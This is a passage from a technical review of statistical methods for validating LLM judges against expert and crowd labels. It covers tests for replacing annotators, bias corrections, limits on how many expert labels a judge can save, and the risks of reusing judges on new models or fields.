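Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. In the example, each harmful answer gets a weight of 10 and each safe one 1.1, so the two groups count equally. The difference *d* rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and the judge fails. Evaluators looking for rare harm should use this version and set a separate limit on how many harmful answers the judge may miss. The weighted test still counts only the net number of errors within each group and doesn't measure how serious they are.

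### When different people label different items

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each annotator to label many items, which is often impossible. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, too few to test an LLM against any one person. The study therefore had to drop the count of wins and report only the advantage probability.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a version for such data. The team includes all three authors of the original test. Their AltRA-Test never uses the identity of the labelers and needs only three or more human labels per item. A computer repeats the following steps several hundred times:

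1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels to form a human panel.
3. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three, chosen at random, with the LLM's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure of agreement, for both panels, and subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's.
5. Add a margin to this change in alpha.

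The LLM passes if the result is positive in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If the physicians' alpha is 0.60, the margin allows it to fall by up to 0.04 when the judge is swapped in. If their alpha is 0.90, the limit is 0.01.

In a panel of two people and an LLM, the LLM is in two of the three pairs of labelers. The panel's total disagreement therefore rises by 10% if the LLM disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with each other, assuming it uses each label about as often as they do. If physicians disagree with each other on 24.4% of answers, the LLM can disagree with them on at most 28%, so it must agree on at least 72%. The original test, with a margin of 0.2, requires 56%.

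This margin also shrinks to nothing when experts agree perfectly, so the judge that flags nothing fails. Even a perfect judge fails in that case, because the result has to be above zero. The margin grows when people disagree a lot, whereas Calderon and colleagues advise a narrower one in that case. Omar and colleagues want the test to work for subjective tasks, in which some disagreement is normal. But the wider margin can also let an LLM pass when the human labels are mostly noise. In their simulations, an LLM that labeled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05, and never when it was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

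### What the AltRA-Test found

Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, which left 201 pairs of model and dataset. The LLM passed in 71 pairs (35%) when prompted to reason first, and in 95 (47%) when each model used its best prompt. The 95 is probably too high, because Omar and colleagues chose the best prompt on the same items they used for the test.

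The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer felt. Many of the 18 models were small ones that anyone can download. The best performer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompt, but human alpha was below 0.2 on five of those, so passing there means little. Without these five, it passed on 11 of 15. Most of the tasks don't require professional training, so the pass rates are weak evidence of how LLM judges would do in medicine or law.

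About 100 items were often enough. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical model first passed at about 111. In simulations with known correct labels, an LLM more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. A less accurate LLM passed less than 5% of the time. Yes-or-no labels need more items, since the more accurate LLM passed only 82% of the time with 200. At the Rwandan clinicians' price of $9.17 per answer, three labels on each of 100 answers would cost about $2,750.

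One dataset of small photographs in ten categories has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. People labeled the photographs with 94% accuracy. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the people. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the other 36 did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right.

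The two tests often disagree about the same judge. Omar and colleagues ran both on the nine datasets that allowed it, using a margin of 0.1 for the older test. The verdicts matched in 68 of 94 cases (72%), with a kappa of about 0.44. On a dataset about irony, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. There are no correct labels to show which test was right. An evaluator who runs both and reports only the favorable one could pass many mediocre judges, so evaluators also have to choose the test before they see the results.

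### Testing whether an LLM blends in

A judge can also differ from people by being too consistent. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed a "Statistical Turing Test" for whether an LLM is indistinguishable from the people in a group. They replace each person in turn with the LLM, recalculate alpha on many random samples of the items, and test whether the average alpha stays within a margin of the original. The LLM fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much.

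This is a demanding standard because GPT-style labels are often more uniform than human ones. The LLM that He and colleagues tested passed on film ratings (*p* = 0.004) but not on PolitiFact, a dataset of political fact-checks (*p* = 0.155). The second result means the data didn't establish that the LLM was close enough to the people, but it doesn't prove that the LLM differed from them.

The margin is again the weak point. Omar and colleagues describe it as the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people who labeled the same items, multiplied by a factor for which the original work recommends no value. The test also needs at least four people, two in each group.

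Requiring an LLM to be indistinguishable from human annotators makes sense when the goal is to imitate the spread of human opinion, as in a simulated survey, but it can give the wrong answer when the goal is to replace an expert. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Gemma 3 12B failed the two-sided test but passed a one-sided version, because its labels had raised agreement. An evaluator who wants accurate labels should not reject a judge only because it raises agreement.

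### What a pass doesn't show

Passing any of these tests shows that an LLM can stand in for the kind of person who supplied the labels. For one of the ten datasets in the 2025 study, undergraduates rated photographs of skin lesions for features such as color and asymmetry. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six students, so it could replace another student, but the result is not evidence that it could replace a dermatologist.

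The same is true of crowdworkers. In the empathy study, crowdworkers' ratings of practical advice agreed with the experts' ratings at a kappa of only 0.34, so a judge that matched the crowd perfectly would agree with the experts just as poorly. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could deliberately pick weak labelers to make an LLM look good, and they ask researchers to report the labelers' qualifications and agreement alongside every result.

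The test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the panel. If three physicians and the judge all miss the same drug interaction, every comparison on that answer is a tie. A judge that catches the interaction does worse, because it disagrees with all three physicians. Omar and colleagues simulated people who, when they made a mistake, chose the same wrong label half the time. A more accurate LLM that didn't share this habit passed 91% of the time, compared with 100% for one that did.

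An overall pass can also hide a failed criterion. In another of the ten datasets, experts judged replies to queer teenagers on ten criteria. With all the criteria combined, GPT-4o won against three of the four experts and passed. When Calderon and colleagues tested each criterion separately, it passed on only three. It failed at judging whether the advice was safe, and no model passed at judging whether the information and resources were accurate. Each criterion had only 88 items, compared with 880 overall, so some of the failures may reflect too little data. On safety, for example, GPT-4o was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was 87% of the time. Still, the overall pass is not good evidence that GPT-4o can replace an expert in judging safety.

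Pooling labelers can also hide a model's failure within a particular group. The dataset on chatbot safety has labels from 123 people, and four models passed the AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues pooled them all. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models narrowly failed among Latinx labelers, but a few narrow failures across 13 tests could be due to chance. The equivalent check for expert panels would be to test specialties or countries separately, with at least three experts from each.

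Finally, a judge that passes the test still makes errors, which distort any total based on its labels. Evaluators can use the experts' labels to correct that total, so they should keep those labels even after the judge passes.

### When there is only one expert

Many projects can afford only one expert, so they can't leave one out. Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting non-experts to label the same sample and treating the expert's labels as correct. The evaluators then test whether the LLM matches the expert about as often as each non-expert does. The remaining steps are the same.

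Suppose a physician labels 100 answers. The judge matches the physician on 80 and a crowdworker matches on 70. They both match on 60, so only the judge matches on 20 answers and only the worker on 10. With a margin of 0.1, *t* is −3.7 and the judge passes easily. The evaluators have good reason to have the judge label the remaining answers instead of that worker. But the judge disagrees with the physician on one answer in five, and the data don't show whether a second physician would have disagreed less.

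The result also depends heavily on who the non-experts are. A judge that passes when compared with inattentive workers, as almost any would, might fail when compared with nurses. If the physician has an unusual view of what counts as harmful, the judge that best matches that view will score highest.

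## Estimating results from a few expert labels and many cheap ones

An LLM judge that can't replace an expert can still reduce the number of expert labels that evaluators need. Evaluators can use the experts' labels both to check the judge and in the final calculation, where adding the judge's labels makes the result more precise. Combining the labels this way corrects a total or an average, but not individual labels.

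Suppose again that an LLM judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 10,000 medical answers, of which 10% are harmful. The judge flags 12.5% of the 10,000 as harmful. The evaluators want to know the true share, so physicians label 200 of the answers, chosen at random.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the oldest of these methods in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Their method rearranges the earlier formula for the share *y* of answers that a judge flags, to give the share *x* that is actually harmful:

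*x* = (*y* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, *x* is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10, the true rate.

A judge's raw rate of harmful labels matches the true rate at only one prevalence. For this judge, that prevalence is 20%, where the harmful answers it misses and the safe answers it flags each make up 4% of all answers, so the errors cancel. When harm is rarer, the raw rate is too high.

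Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend publishing the corrected rate with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. They simulated a judge that recognized 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 expert labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels where the raw rate was about right. The corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

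The squared standard error of the corrected rate is

[*y*(1 − *y*) ÷ *N* + (1 − *x*)² × *V*(specificity) + *x*² × *V*(sensitivity)] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here *N* is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and *V* is the squared standard error of each accuracy rate. The physicians' 200 labels include only about 20 harmful answers, so the standard error of the sensitivity is 0.09. The specificity is estimated from 180 safe answers, and its standard error is 0.016. The corrected rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The physicians' labels alone would give 2.1 points, so in this case the evaluators would do better to ignore the judge.

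Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity because it applies to 90% of the answers, even though it is known more precisely than the sensitivity. If the judge had flagged 12 of the 180 safe answers instead of 9, the corrected rate would fall to 8.0%. If it had caught 14 of the 20 harmful answers instead of 16, the corrected rate would rise to 11.5%.

Lee and colleagues also work out when this correction works better than using the expert labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and judge labels are unlimited, both have to exceed 85% even in the most favorable case, when half the answers are harmful. When 10% of the answers are harmful, the threshold from their formula is about 93%.

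The correction becomes very unstable when the judge is poor, because its divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade a small model's answers to biology questions. The divisor was only 0.09 for one judge and 0.18 for the other, and the corrected intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

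### Putting bounds on the error rates

When expert labels are scarce, evaluators can reduce this instability by ruling out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It chooses the values that best fit all the labels while keeping each error rate within a range that has a 75% probability of containing it, given the expert labels.

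On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe AI responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more expert labels would. Splitting the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels.

The disadvantage is that wrong bounds introduce an error that more data won't remove. In the example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of the true 5% would move the estimate from 10% to 11.2%, however many answers the judge labeled. When 10% of answers are harmful, an error in the false-alarm rate matters about nine times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. Shen and colleagues take their bounds from the same expert labels they use for the estimate. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover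 reusing the labels this way, although doing so worked well in their tests.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, doesn't use the judge's error rates at all. It measures how far the judge's labels differ from the experts' on average and adjusts the total by that amount:

estimate = average judge label on all items + average of (expert label − judge label) on the expert-labeled items

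Suppose that, by chance, the judge flags 30 of the 200 answers in the random sample (15%), compared with 12.5% of the full set. The physicians label 23 of the 200 as harmful (11.5%), including 19 of the 30 the judge flagged. The physicians' labels alone would give an estimate of 11.5%, while prediction-powered inference gives 12.5 + (11.5 − 15) = 9.0%.

The method was right to lower the estimate, because the sample contained too many suspicious answers. But it went too far, treating every extra flag as an extra harmful answer when only about two-thirds of flagged answers are harmful. A tuned version fixes this with a multiplier, λ:

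estimate = average expert label + λ × (average judge label on all items − average judge label on the expert-labeled items)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value here is about 0.62, which is the share of flagged answers that are harmful (64%) minus the share of unflagged answers that are harmful (2%). The estimate is then 11.5 − 0.62 × 2.5, or about 10%.

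With yes-or-no labels, evaluators can get the same result without choosing λ. The physicians found harm in 19 of the 30 flagged answers and 4 of the 170 unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by the shares of flagged and unflagged answers in the full set gives 0.125 × 19/30 + 0.875 × 4/170 = 10.0%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples, no standard method using only these labels is more precise.

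For judges that give ratings, they recommend using the expert-labeled items to estimate the average expert score for each judge rating. This works better than a single multiplier if, for example, experts score the items the judge rates 4 and 5 about the same but score the items it rates 3 much lower.

### Why a poor judge doesn't bias the estimate

Suppose the judge flags about 50% of answers at random. If the physicians find harm in about 10% of their sample, the average difference between their labels and the judge's is about −40 percentage points. Adding that difference to the judge's 50% still gives 10% on average.

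This works because the physicians' sample is random, so its average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the full set. That holds whether the judge's errors come from favoring long answers, lacking medical knowledge or anything else. A poor judge adds noise, which can make an untuned estimate less precise than one based on the expert labels alone. Tuning moves λ toward zero when the judge is poor, and the estimate then approaches the experts' average.

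Kim derives the same kind of estimate from the statistics of missing data, treating the expert labels as missing for most items. The estimator is doubly robust, which means it is valid if either the predictions of the experts' labels or the probabilities of sending each item to an expert are correct. Evaluators set those probabilities themselves, so the estimate is valid even if the predictions are bad. If the probabilities vary between items, evaluators divide the difference between each item's expert label and its prediction by that item's probability.

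This protection doesn't hold for a convenience sample, or for a random sample if the physicians skip the answers they find hard. The method also treats the expert labels as correct, so any error the physicians share stays in the corrected rate.

### How the methods compare

The formulas from Chen and colleagues give these results for the example, with 200 expert labels and 9,800 answers that only the judge labels:

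| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by error rates | 2.3 | 166 |
| Expert labels alone | 2.1 | 200 |
| Average difference, untuned | 1.8 | 270 |
| Average difference, tuned | 1.6 | 366 |

The judge's raw rate has a standard error of only 0.3 points, but it is 2.5 points too high.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. For each pair, they set aside about 10% of the votes (41 to 49) to correct the judge. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the error-rate correction, 35 to 44 with the untuned difference and 27 to 30 with the tuned one.

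However, averaging those 41 to 49 votes without using the judge would give an interval only about 23 to 26 points wide. The tuned method was much better than the error-rate correction, but these judges agreed too poorly with users to add useful information.

Fiedler's results are a better argument for making any correction at all. On a set of math questions, Gemma 3 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate than another small model. Estimates from the judges' raw labels put it behind by 3.8 or 4.6 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Tuned estimates, which used separate expert labels for each model, put it less than one point behind, with intervals that included the true difference.

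On biology, where the judges were poor, three of the four tuned intervals missed the true difference, probably because the questions the experts labeled were unusual in some way. Fiedler blames the quality of the judges, but the tuned method relies mostly on the expert labels when a judge is poor.

Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction remains valid when the expert-labeled sample has a different share of harmful answers from the full set, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. They also show that the untuned average difference becomes biased when the shares differ. This may happen because evaluators filled the sample with harmful examples or took it from an older collection without known selection probabilities.

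Fiedler recommends that evaluators name whichever method they use and report the number of expert labels, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

### Testing whether a system meets a safety limit

Evaluators sometimes need to decide whether a failure rate is below a limit, such as 15% harmful answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. The judge in the example flags 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, so at 15% harm it would flag 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 16.25% of answers. The test then subtracts a safety margin for chance and for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 200 expert labels and a 5% risk of passing an unsafe system, the margin is 3.2 points, so the system passes if the judge flags less than 13.0% of answers.

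The judge flags 12.5%, so the system narrowly passes. If the evaluators repeated the whole exercise with new samples, a system with a true rate of 10% would pass roughly 60% of the time. A test based on the physicians' 200 labels alone would pass it roughly 65% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive a condition the judge must meet for their test to have the higher pass rate, and this judge does not meet it.

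If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points and the system would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than their own test, but neither approach came close to a test that used the exact error rates. They still prefer to estimate the rates, because evaluators can then see what kind of mistakes a judge makes and choose a better judge. The 5% risk is approximate, and the approximation gets worse when failures are rare or there are very few expert labels.

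### How many expert labels to collect

Kim's formula gives the number of expert labels needed before the work starts. Suppose *n\** expert labels would be enough without a judge, the judge labels *N* items, and *R*² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the experts'. The number of expert labels needed is then

*n* = *n\** × (1 − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*² × *n\** ÷ *N*)

When *R*² is 0.70, matching the precision of 200 expert labels alone takes 65 expert labels if the judge labels 2,000 items, and about 93 if it labels 400. Evaluators need at least 200 × 0.30 = 60 expert labels, however many items the judge labels.

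High percent agreement doesn't guarantee a high *R*². For yes-or-no labels,

*R*² = *x*(1 − *x*) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² ÷ [*y*(1 − *y*)]

The table applies both formulas to the example judge when it labels 10,000 answers.

| True share harmful | Percent agreement | *R*² | Expert labels needed to match 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.58 | 86 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.46 | 109 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.18 | 165 |

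At 10% prevalence, even unlimited judge labels would reduce the number of expert labels needed by less than half. At 2%, they would reduce it by less than a fifth, even though agreement is highest there. As AI systems become safer, a judge with fixed error rates therefore becomes less useful for measuring how safe they are.

Having the judge label everything can cost more than it saves. In the Rwandan study, a clinician's label cost $9.17 and the most expensive judge's cost about 12 cents. At those prices, 10,000 judge labels would cost $1,200 and save 91 expert labels worth about $830. With only 1,000 judge labels, the evaluators would need 119 expert labels instead of 109, but they would spend $120 to save about $740.

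Evaluators have to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and small pilots can be misleading. In a pilot with 20 harmful answers, *R*² would be about 0.37 if the judge caught 14 of them and 0.56 if it caught 18. If evaluators plan for 0.46 and the true value is 0.37, their 109 expert labels will give the precision of about 173 labels instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

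The same formulas apply to crowdworkers, whose shared errors are less of a problem here than in majority voting. In the earlier example with the former nurse, the crowd's majority label identified only 60 of the 100 harmful answers. But that label still has an *R*² of 0.57, so with enough crowd labels it could replace more than half of the expert labels needed to estimate the overall rate.

### Choosing which items the experts label

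Expert labels are most useful on the kinds of items where the judge predicts them badly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the judge predicts expert labels with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 expert labels takes 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, only seven more. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9%, when the judge was very good on one group and almost useless on the other. A badly chosen split can waste many more labels than a good one saves. Labeling 150 items in the first group and 45 in the second takes 195 labels to reach the same precision as the 94.

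Splitting the sample by the judge's verdicts can help more. In the example, about 64% of flagged answers are harmful, so a physician's decision on any one of them is hard to predict, while nearly all unflagged answers are safe. It is best to divide the 200 labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its expert labels, which gives 63 flagged answers and 137 unflagged ones. A random sample would contain about 25 and 175.

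Once the two groups are weighted by their true sizes, the standard error falls from 1.6 to 1.4 percentage points. The 200 labels then give the same precision as about 480 random ones without a judge. But the 137 unflagged answers will include only about three harmful ones, so the usual confidence interval will be rough.

### Why a judge may save at most half of the expert labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no method of correcting a judge's labels with expert labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half if the judge labels items correctly no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. This limit holds even if the judge labels an unlimited number of items.

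The theorem assumes that experts label a random sample, that both experts and judge give yes-or-no labels, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the estimate is unbiased. Comparing the judge's agreement with the system's score makes most sense when grading an answer is about as hard as producing it. Dorner and colleagues had in mind the common situation in which a new model is better than the models available to judge it.

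An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a system fails on 2% of 10,000 answers and the judge is also wrong on 2% of them. In the best case for the evaluators, the judge catches all 200 failures and wrongly flags 200 good answers. Estimating how often the judge is wrong takes as many expert labels as estimating how often the system fails, so the untuned correction saves no expert labels.

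The tuned correction does better because it uses the fact that every unflagged answer is good. Only the 400 flagged answers, 4% of the total, are uncertain, and each has a 50% chance of being a failure. A 50–50 label has a variance of 0.25, so the average remaining variance across all answers is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010. Without the judge, it is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020. The correction leaves about half the variance, so the evaluators need about half as many expert labels.

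A judge that never flags anything also agrees with the experts on 98% of these answers, but it saves no expert labels.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on the chat comparisons in MT-Bench. Using the judges saved less than half of the labels in nearly every case, and often much less, even in some cases where the judge was slightly better than the system. The exception was when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. These models are now old, but the theorem holds for any judge and system that meet its conditions.

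### When the limit doesn't apply

The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system it grades. If the judge makes half as many, the theoretical maximum reduction in expert labels rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a factor of 20. Using a strong commercial model to grade a small, cheap one could therefore save far more than half of the expert labels.

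These are upper limits, and actual savings can be much smaller. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 6.5% of answers and the medical system on 10%, so the theoretical maximum is a factor of about 3.1. The actual maximum for this judge is 1.9. If only 2% of the answers were harmful, the judge would be wrong more often than the system, and the actual maximum would fall to 1.2.

Reference answers and detailed rubrics can make grading much easier than answering. A judge that couldn't work out a maximum dose may still recognize a wrong one when given the correct dose. Suppose such help raised the example judge's sensitivity to 0.95 and its specificity to 0.99. By Kim's formula, 30 expert labels would then give the same precision as 200. But 30 random answers would include only about three harmful ones, too few to confirm that the judge is that good. Evaluators should collect more expert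 labels than the formula requires when they expect so few failures.

A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no, so that a doubtful answer counts for less than an obvious failure. On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities always increased the savings in expert labels. The savings slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model that was five percentage points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for a stronger model. Probabilities therefore don't remove the limit when the system being evaluated is better than the judge.

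The theorem also doesn't cover evaluators who use the judge's labels to decide which items the experts see. In the medical example, having experts label 63 flagged and 137 unflagged answers made each expert label worth about 2.4 random ones, compared with 1.8 when the sample was random. Dorner and colleagues point out that the same kind of limit still applies within each group. When they split MMLU into its 57 subjects, the additional savings in expert labels from using the judge rarely exceeded a factor of two within a subject, even when the judge was the stronger model.

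## Using the labels on new items, new models and new fields

Evaluators often want to reuse a judge they have already checked on next month's answers, a newer AI system or another branch of medicine without paying the experts again. This is safe only if the judge has the same error rates on the new material as on the validation sample. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of best practices for LLM judges, notes that people often assume the rates are the same because an earlier study validated the judge.

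Lee and colleagues' correction depends on this assumption, which they defend by arguing that evaluators use the same judge and prompt on both sets. They acknowledge that an answer's length and style may also affect the verdict. The kind of mistake an answer contains can affect it too, and that is probably the bigger problem.

### How the error rates change

Suppose the example judge catches 95% of obviously harmful answers and 50% of subtly harmful ones. If two-thirds of the harmful answers are obvious, its sensitivity is 0.80. A newer AI system may no longer give obviously harmful answers. The judge's sensitivity on that system's answers would then be 0.50, even though the judge and its prompt haven't changed.

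A new field has the same effect if most of its harmful answers involve drugs that the judge assesses poorly. Suppose 10% of the answers in the new field are harmful, and the judge's sensitivity there is 0.50 while its specificity is still 0.95. The judge flags 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.095 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 6%. The evaluators would conclude that the AI system is safer in the new field, even though harm is just as common there.

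Researchers can't detect the mistake from the judge's labels alone, because the judge would also flag 9.5% of the answers if its error rates hadn't changed and 6% of the answers were harmful. They need new expert labels to distinguish the two situations.

Fiedler derives a formula for the error that old rates introduce. If *x* is the true share of harmful answers, the corrected figure is off by

[*x* × change in sensitivity − (1 − *x*) × change in specificity] ÷ (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

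In the example, the 30-point fall in sensitivity lowers the estimate by 4 points. A fall of just 5 points in specificity would raise it by 6. If specificity also fell by 3.3 points, the two effects would cancel and the corrected total would be exactly right, but the judge would still miss half of the harmful answers.

The mix of items can shift even when the new items are of the same kind, for example when patients start asking about a newly approved drug. A change in the rubric, unlike a shift in the mix, can make the reference labels themselves wrong, as when Japanese physicians replaced the Brazilian emergency number. The judge can also change. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, and they describe their own results as a snapshot of March and April 2026.

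### Reusing a judge on a different AI system

Fiedler tested whether evaluators who have labels for their current model, Qwen 2.5 7B, can compare it with a challenger, Gemma 3 12B, without labeling the challenger's answers. A judge read each model's reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, and the judge's uncorrected labels gave 69.9%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from Qwen's answers lowered it to 24.4%, because the correction treated the judge's extra rejections of Gemma's correct answers as real errors. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

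Reusing the judge's error rates from one model for another can be unsafe even when the rates don't differ significantly. On math questions, Youden's J was 0.12 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, a difference that could have been due to chance. Reusing Qwen's rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead, and the difference in error rates explains most of that mistake. Fiedler recommends estimating the rates separately for each model before sharing them, but doing so uses up much of what sharing them would save.

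These judges were fairly weak. With a good judge, the same change in error rates would distort the corrected figure less, because the formula divides by a larger number. But the uncorrected biology figure was much closer to the truth than the corrected one, so correcting with error rates taken from elsewhere can be worse than not correcting.

Newer systems' answers can be harder to judge, even for a model trained as a judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. Some judges were trained on answers from weaker, mostly older models, and others on answers from stronger models. On difficult math problems, every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers.

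Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on the same test, by up to 7.6 percentage points, so although those answers may be harder for any judge, that isn't the whole explanation. These judges also did nearly as well on the weaker models' answers as the judges trained on those answers, and sometimes better. Evaluators who train a judge should therefore use recent answers. The study used small models as judges, and the effect may be smaller for a large model that evaluators prompt without training.

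### From one field or benchmark to another

Fiedler's data also cover four subjects. The table shows how well another judge, Gemma 4 31B, graded Gemma 3's answers in each.

| Subject | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 88% | 76% |
| Biology | 75% | 44% |
| Law | 77% | 62% |
| Engineering | 48% | 89% |

The judge was lenient in biology and harsh in engineering, so no single pair of error rates would work for both. Error rates measured in math wouldn't help much in law either. Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's law answers, although only 33% were correct. Correcting the 72% with Mistral Large's math error rates would give an estimate of about 59% correct.

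Accuracy can vary just as much within a field. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had models label 200 items from each of five expert-labeled datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o matched the experts on 84.5% of items in one legal dataset and 44.5% in another, and three other models showed nearly the same gap. The models are now old, and the two tasks may not be equally hard for people, but it is still too broad to claim that a model has been "validated on legal text".

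The ranking of judges doesn't carry over reliably from one benchmark to another either. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, 11 moved at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling 15 places according to the paper's table of kappas (14 in the abstract). The rankings on MT-Bench and JudgeBench have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.50.

Some of this movement means little because the MT-Bench kappas are so close together. But Llama's kappa fell from 0.465 on MT-Bench to 0.283 on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7's rose from 0.430 to 0.715.

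Transfer can work when the fields and the criteria are similar. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used 195 role-played conversations from one university. Students played doctors in two of the three sets and teachers in the third, and experts rated each conversation. Small LLM judges scored skills such as paraphrasing, and a statistical model used those scores, along with measures of voice and facial expression, to predict the experts' ratings. When the statistical model was trained on two sets and tested on the third, its rank correlation with the experts averaged 0.53. Training it on the same set it was tested on gave 0.42, and the gap remained when the two approaches used the same amount of training data.

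The experts' rating forms had a lot in common, which probably made this possible. Asking one of the judges about skills from those forms instead of general qualities raised its correlation from 0.32 to 0.42. But this result covers only the ranking of the conversations. Hallmen and André point out that a judge's score of 3 can mean something different in a medical consultation than in a talk with a parent, so a pass mark set for one may be wrong for the other.

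Evaluators can also check the judge again in each field. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) did this for GPT-5 nano with 60 answers from an engineering forum and 60 from a cooking forum. The judge agreed with people 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking. People agreed with each other 69% of the time on average on engineering and 77% on cooking. With 60 answers per field, each figure could be off by about 12 points, so this check would catch a large drop in the judge's quality but not a moderate one.

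### When an LLM filters the test questions

Extending an evaluation can also change what it measures. For example, evaluators who generate many new items may have an LLM remove those whose labels look wrong. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs of sentences, one intended to be acceptable and the other not. A language model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. About 20 crowdworkers had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 native speakers had judged each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs.

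The main filter used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each sentence separately and removed a pair if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. This removed questions that people could answer but language models often got wrong. Among the pairs whose labels most people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on the removed pairs than on the kept ones. Filtering raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

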